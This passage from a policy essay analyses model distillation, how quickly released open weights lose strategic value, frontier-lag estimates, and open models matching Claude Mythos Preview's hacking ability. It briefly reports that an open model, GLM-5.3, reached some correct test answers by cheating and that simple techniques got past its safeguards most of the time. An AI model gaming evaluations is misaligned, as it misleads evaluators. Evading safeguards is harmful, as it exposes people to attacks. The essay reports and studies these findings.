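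*Antidistillation is Cheap* proposes giving spoiled reasoning only to users the developer considers illegitimate, so the developer must again identify them. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes these defences as being at an early stage and proposes testing them against attackers with different numbers of queries and different prompts. Toner (2026) told the US Senate in April that companies must balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use.

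### How much does distillation explain?

Anthropic wrote in February that the accused laboratories' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* treats this copying as a threat to American national security. In December, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, called the influence of copying on Chinese models "plausibly significant". They single it out from other American help, such as smuggled chips and purchased training environments, partly because they think it is easier to stop.

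Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial. He accepts that the amount alleged against Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve a model, but thinks the amount alleged against DeepSeek would have a negligible effect. He also argues that the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training favours the attempts that score well. The student model has to make those attempts itself, and generating them takes most of the computing power. A second Interconnects essay, *The distillation panic*, warns that talk of "attacks" could make an ordinary research method look criminal.

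The later accusations weaken Lambert's point about scale, since the July figure for DeepSeek is about 80 times the one he dismissed. His point about reinforcement learning holds up better, although Anthropic says that Zhipu and Xiaomi used Claude to grade answers and that Alibaba used it to help build training environments. A teacher model can therefore do some of the work of reinforcement learning, but the student model must still make its own attempts.

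Nobody has published a comparison of two versions of a leading Chinese model, one trained with the harvested answers and one without, which would show how much distillation helps. The earlier chip arithmetic allows a rough estimate. Rhodium Group's figure of a sixfold American advantage in computing power implied a lag of nearly 16 months. With training compute still growing fourfold a year, a six-month lag would correspond to only a twofold advantage (4^0.5 = 2), leaving a factor of three to be explained. If distillation accounted for all of it, ending distillation would lengthen the lag by about nine and a half months. Better methods and a heavier concentration of chips on a few training runs probably account for some of it, so the effect would be smaller.

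Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers, in turn, now build products on Chinese open models. They have permission to do so because the weights are public.

### Does the copier still need chips?

Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because extracting answers at scale and training on them takes advanced chips. The training itself can be fairly cheap, however. Take a model like Kimi K2, with 32 billion active parameters, and 400 billion tokens of harvested text, the top of Lambert's February estimate. By the 6ND rule, training would take

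6 × (32 × 10^9) × (400 × 10^9) ≈ 7.7 × 10^22

operations, or 2.6% of what K2's original training took. On the earlier assumptions, 512 H100 chips could finish in less than six days. Training a smaller model of 32 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens would take one eight-chip server about 19 days.

These figures leave out making a capable student, but anyone can now download one. They also leave out producing the answers, which the teacher's owner does on its own chips. Lambert calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute" and thinks it is much easier to get access to a banned service than to smuggle tens of thousands of chips. Chip controls therefore do little to stop a developer from collecting answers and training on them. They have more effect on the original training and on reinforcement learning, which a developer needs to do more than imitate.

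A student model usually lags behind its teacher, though the lag can be short. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A student can also overtake its teacher. Lambert cites a period when Claude Sonnet, a smaller model, was ahead of the larger Opus, which he attributes largely to good distillation from versions of Opus inside Anthropic.

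The usual delay in copying gives more protection against some rivals than others. A country that relies on copying will find it hard to take the lead, and tilmanr and Schaeffer ask how quickly China would catch up if American companies slowed down. The more China's progress depends on copying, the less progress it could make if those companies' models stopped improving. The delay protects less against criminals, who need only a model that is good enough. If the student model's developer publishes its weights, nobody can withdraw an ability that the original developer had offered only through a paid service.

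### Where the uranium comparison fails

Someone can use a model's answers to help build another model, even if the original's weights never leave their secure enclave and the builder never imports a restricted chip. Enriched uranium can't be copied by studying it, so a government that locks up its stock and controls the centrifuges has covered both ways of getting the material, theft and production.

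A model's answers are more like spent reactor fuel than enriched uranium. A customer who buys a reactor for peaceful purposes also gets spent fuel that contains plutonium, and India made its 1974 device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Suppliers require safeguards on the spent fuel and sometimes take it back. Inspectors can count fuel rods at a customer's plant, but an AI developer can't find out which answers its customers have saved or take them back.

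The limits on outgoing data that protect weights don't prevent this kind of copying, because they have to let ordinary answers to customers through. At four bytes per token and Lambert's lower figure for length, Alibaba's alleged exchanges would come to about 6 terabytes, more than four times the size of K3's published files, and all of it would have left as such answers.

The remaining option is to control who may use the model. By September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use at the time. The Commerce Department could cite distillation to argue that access is an export, though the Harvard Law Review essay doubts this theory. Developers could also offer their best models only through their own products, but Lambert does not expect any leading laboratory to stop selling direct access soon.

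## How long released weights keep their strategic value

Published weights become outdated as better models appear, while fissile material hardly ages. Uranium-235 has a half-life of 704 million years and plutonium-239 one of 24,100 years, so a stock of plutonium-239 loses only about 0.14% of its atoms in 50 years. An old stockpile stays dangerous until somebody burns it in a reactor or otherwise makes it unusable. Tritium, a form of hydrogen that weapon designers use to increase a warhead's yield, has a half-life of only 12.3 years, so a stock shrinks by about 5.5% a year and a nuclear-armed state has to keep replenishing it.

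A file of weights doesn't decay. Its value compared with newer models falls much faster than a stock of tritium decays, but the harm it can do may not fall.

### A half-life for weights

Suppose that the ability of the best models, on some measure, doubles every d months. A model that matched the best on the day of its release will have, after t months, a relative standing of

R = 2^(−t/d)

where 1 means level with the frontier. The standing halves every d months, so d is the model's strategic half-life.

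The best-known estimate of how quickly AI capability doubles comes from METR, an American research organisation that tests AI systems. METR rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and in January 2026 it reported a doubling time of a little over four months since 2023. If the doubling time is seven months, a model that matches the frontier at release will have about 30% of the frontier's task length a year later. If it is four months, the model will have an eighth, a decline that takes tritium 37 years through radioactive decay.

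Released models usually start out behind. If a model trails the frontier by L months when its weights come out, its standing after t months is

R = 2^(−(L + t)/d)

With d at four months, a model that starts three months behind stands at 59% on its first day and 21% six months later.

METR's tasks are mostly software work that a program can score, so the trend is weak evidence about persuasion or laboratory work. The percentages also leave out price, speed and the number of chips running each copy. They don't measure a model's value to a particular user either. For someone whose task takes two hours, a model that manages four-hour tasks is worth more than half as much as one that manages eight-hour tasks.

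The choice of scale matters too. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points, on a general index that combines many tests. On such a scale, a released model falls behind by a steady two points a month, and "half the frontier" has no clear meaning.

The comparison with isotopes is also imperfect because a model's strategic half-life depends entirely on other people's progress, whereas plutonium's half-life is a physical property of the material. If the leading developers stopped improving their models, weights already released would keep their relative value indefinitely.

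### How far behind the best released models are

L in the formula is the frontier lag, and estimates from the second half of 2026 range from about two months to seven. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the lowest estimates, using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which is designed to compare models from different years. For each major open release, Raschka measured the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score to the day the open model's weights became public.

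When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was level with Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. By 3 December that lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. At launch, three earlier leading releases lagged by 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B), 95 days (Kimi K3) and 130 days (DeepSeek-R1).

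Open models seem to lag further behind closed ones in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) found that the top open model on an index of cyber tests, GLM-5.3, matched a score closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had estimated the cyber lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

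Some of the disagreement is due to timing. Epoch AI made its cyber estimate before the weights of K3.1 Pro were released. Moonshot had already been offering the model through its own online service since 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). On Raschka's measure, the lag behind Fable 5.1 was 52 days when customers could first use K3.1 Pro, 64 days when they could download it, and 93 days a month after that.

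The choice of test matters more. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, illustrates this because several groups tested it. The tracker *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses Artificial Analysis's main index of general ability. AISI ran short tests of individual hacking skills and longer attacks on simulated networks. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, assessed general and cyber ability.

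| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Individual hacking skills, British tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Cyber ability, American tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| General ability, American tests | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| Attack on a simulated network, British test | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

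The longest lag in the table is about twice the shortest, although the model is the same. Open models also aren't always further behind in hacking than in other work. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cyber ability than in general ability, while Epoch AI's averages show the opposite.

AISI treats its network result as weaker evidence than its skill tests because it tested models on only a few networks. When a model stalls partway through an attack, testers also can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't sustain a long plan. Planning may be the more general problem. Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind on a test unrelated to hacking, in which they reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

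Kimi K3 shows how uneven a model's abilities can be. It was about three months behind on Raschka's general measure. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it failed in all 41 tasks to produce an exploit that let attackers run code of their choice on the target, while the strongest models succeeded in 20 on average. The Decoder suggests that these results fit the accusation that Moonshot distilled Claude. This is plausible, because a model trained on another model's answers would learn least about the subjects on which that model refuses to help, but the results don't prove the accusation.

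Developers can also tune a model for tests whose questions are public, sometimes unintentionally, because the questions end up in the training data. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. Public tests therefore probably understate the lag.

Long-run trends are harder still to measure. In the tracker, the gap is widest, at 9.8 months, at the release of DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, but in the comparison of 17 benchmarks it is smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 a month later. SemiAnalysis, a research company that covers chips and AI, argues that comparing models from different eras on a single fixed set of benchmarks is misleading, because old tests become too easy to separate new models and new tests are too hard for old ones. Astral Codex Ten puts the lag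 at about six months and says it has held for several years. Six months is a reasonable round figure for difficult work, but the record is too noisy to show that the lag has been stable.

If the lag is used as preparation time, the "adaptation buffer" that Toner describes, it should be counted from when a laboratory first has a capability, not from when it starts selling it. Raschka's method omits the time between the two, and Raschka acknowledges that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A government with early access to those models has more time to prepare than the published lag implies. A hospital's IT department has no such access, so its preparation time begins at the public launch or later.

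### Why leaders stay ahead while abilities spread

The lag persists even though the cost of matching any given model keeps falling. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why with a simple model. A developer spends i dollars on computing power. Hardware prices determine how many operations b the money buys, and training methods determine the performance p that those operations produce:

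b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

As hardware gets cheaper and methods get better, reaching a fixed level of performance takes less money each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A fixed budget also buys more performance each year, which they call the performance effect.

Their example of the access effect is an image classifier with 93% accuracy, which cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The two trends they cite explain most of this 200-fold fall. The computing needed for this kind of task halved every nine months, and the computing a dollar buys doubled about every two years. Together these trends halve the cost about every six and a half months, a roughly 160-fold fall over four years.

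The performance effect helps the biggest spenders as well. If everyone gets the improvements at the same time, they keep their lead and discover each new ability first, including the dangerous ones. In practice, they have also increased their spending faster than others and kept some methods to themselves, which widens the gap.

Someone who downloads published weights doesn't have to wait for the access effect, but the performance effect still benefits whoever keeps paying for new training runs. Interconnects describes the commercial result as "perpetual catch-up", in which closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible and open models then make those tasks much cheaper.

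### Uses that lose value and uses that don't

How much value a released model loses as it falls behind newer ones depends on its use. Pilz and colleagues point to zero-sum competition, such as trading or a lawsuit, in which the side with the better model may take most of the reward even if its advantage is small. The same applies to an army whose AI plans against another army's AI. For such uses, the strategic half-life is a fair guide to how quickly a model loses value, and a very valuable model may be worth little within a year.

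Some tasks also have performance ceilings. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further progress has hardly mattered. A released model that already does a task well enough remains just as useful for it when a better model appears. Many harmful tasks are like this. If a model can write a working exploit for an unpatched server, it can still do so two years later, when the frontier has advanced by several doublings.

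The danger from a fixed ability therefore has a separate half-life, which depends on repairs. Suppose that a model can attack a certain set of machines, and that each month their owners fix a share r of those still exposed. The share left after t months is

E = (1 − r)^t

and the time for it to fall by half is

log(2) / −log(1 − r)

If owners fix 10% of the remaining vulnerable machines each month, half the machines are safe after 6.6 months; at 2%, it takes almost three years. These rates are invented, but the formula doesn't include the frontier's doubling time. Where nobody makes repairs, the repair rate r is zero and the danger lasts as long as the machines do, which is closer to plutonium's slow decay than to tritium's faster decay.

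A better frontier model reduces this danger only if defenders use it to raise r. Pilz and colleagues expected this to be possible in cybersecurity, where the owners of leading models could find flaws before attackers exploited them with weaker models. They were less hopeful about biotechnology, where attackers may have the advantage even when defenders have better models.

Meanwhile, the released model can improve. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said that the model had the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Post-training is the further training that developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text. The two releases were only about two months apart. Few of the people who downloaded GLM-5.2 could have matched the result, because they lacked Z.ai's engineers and chips. But the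 case shows that further training can raise a model's ability well above its level on release day, so a safety test before release can underestimate what users will eventually be able to do with the weights.

### Claude Mythos Preview as a test case

The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview provides a practical test of these ideas. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. The relevant measures are how long models with released weights took to match that ability and how much the defenders repaired in that time.

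Claude Mythos Preview was a large step forward in cyber capabilities. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that it solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges. No model had solved any at that level before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) reviews the public evidence and concludes that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

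Open models were well short of this in early summer. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. Kimi K3, whose weights were released at the end of July, reached step 17 and completed the attack once in ten attempts. AISI cautioned in July that its four-to-seven-month estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump.

GLM-5.3 then nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that it built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote for Anthropic on 29 September that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

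One reason for caution is that Anthropic competes with Z.ai. Another is that the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 had reached some correct answers by cheating (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months would also put GLM-5.3, released in August, level with models from January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. GLM-5.3 may therefore have matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits without matching it at everything else.

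The evidence is clearer for Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier ones. K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which represented the frontier of closed models in June 2026, two months after Mythos Preview. K3.1 Pro's weights became public just under seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

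Released weights therefore took between four and seven months to reach the April ability, depending on whether GLM-5.3 counts. That is faster than Ho's estimate suggested. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend and open models had followed the trend at their usual distance, catching up should have taken 11 to 14 months. In this case, defenders had no more time after an unusually large jump at the frontier than they would have had after an ordinary one. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" while open models have become more capable.

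The relative value of that ability fell over the same months. Neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete AISI's hardest network. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models had done so by the start of December. An intelligence agency would now prefer the OpenAI models to anything it could download, but the difference matters much less to a criminal looking for a weakly defended company.

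### What defenders repaired in the meantime

Fasano and colleagues report that defenders in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Finding a vulnerability protects users only after a developer writes a fix and they install it. The defenders' head start was therefore real, but the number of vulnerabilities they found is an upper limit on how many of them it helped to fix.

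*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's experiment in using GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox's security fixes into attacks. Firefox's code is public, so a fix shows attackers where the flaw is before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours for each attack, and the fastest took 12. A victim who merely visited the attacker's web page could lose files and saved passwords. More fixes can therefore give attackers more clues, unless users get the fixes quickly.

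Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on the Firefox research, including preparation, so the $1,000 cost of each finished attack understates what a beginner would have to spend. GLM-5.3 also had to combine the published fixes with a separate, unpublished flaw to attack the most recent versions of Firefox. The researchers reported the flaw to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder.

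Google's Chrome withstood the same kind of attack, although the researchers spent about another $100,000 attacking it. They warn that better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed, and K3.1 Pro's weights came out five days after they published. Still, the result suggests that good defences can protect a particular product from a dangerous model, at least for a time.

Both browsers now ship updates every week. A fix that becomes public just after one update can still leave users exposed for most of a week, several times as long as GLM-5.3 needed. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship. That would help with open code like Firefox's, but AI is getting better at working out a fix from the finished program. Anthropic has shown that Mythos could do this with Windows.

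According to Blanco's summary of Nathan Lambert's argument, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its weights came out. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It does count against predictions of immediate disaster, but victims seldom learn which model an attacker used, and a month is a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool.

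The head start will also help some users much more than others. Someone whose browser updates itself may be safe from a given flaw within days, but a factory controller or hospital scanner that nobody updates will still have its flaws years later, and a copy of GLM-5.3 will still be able to exploit them.
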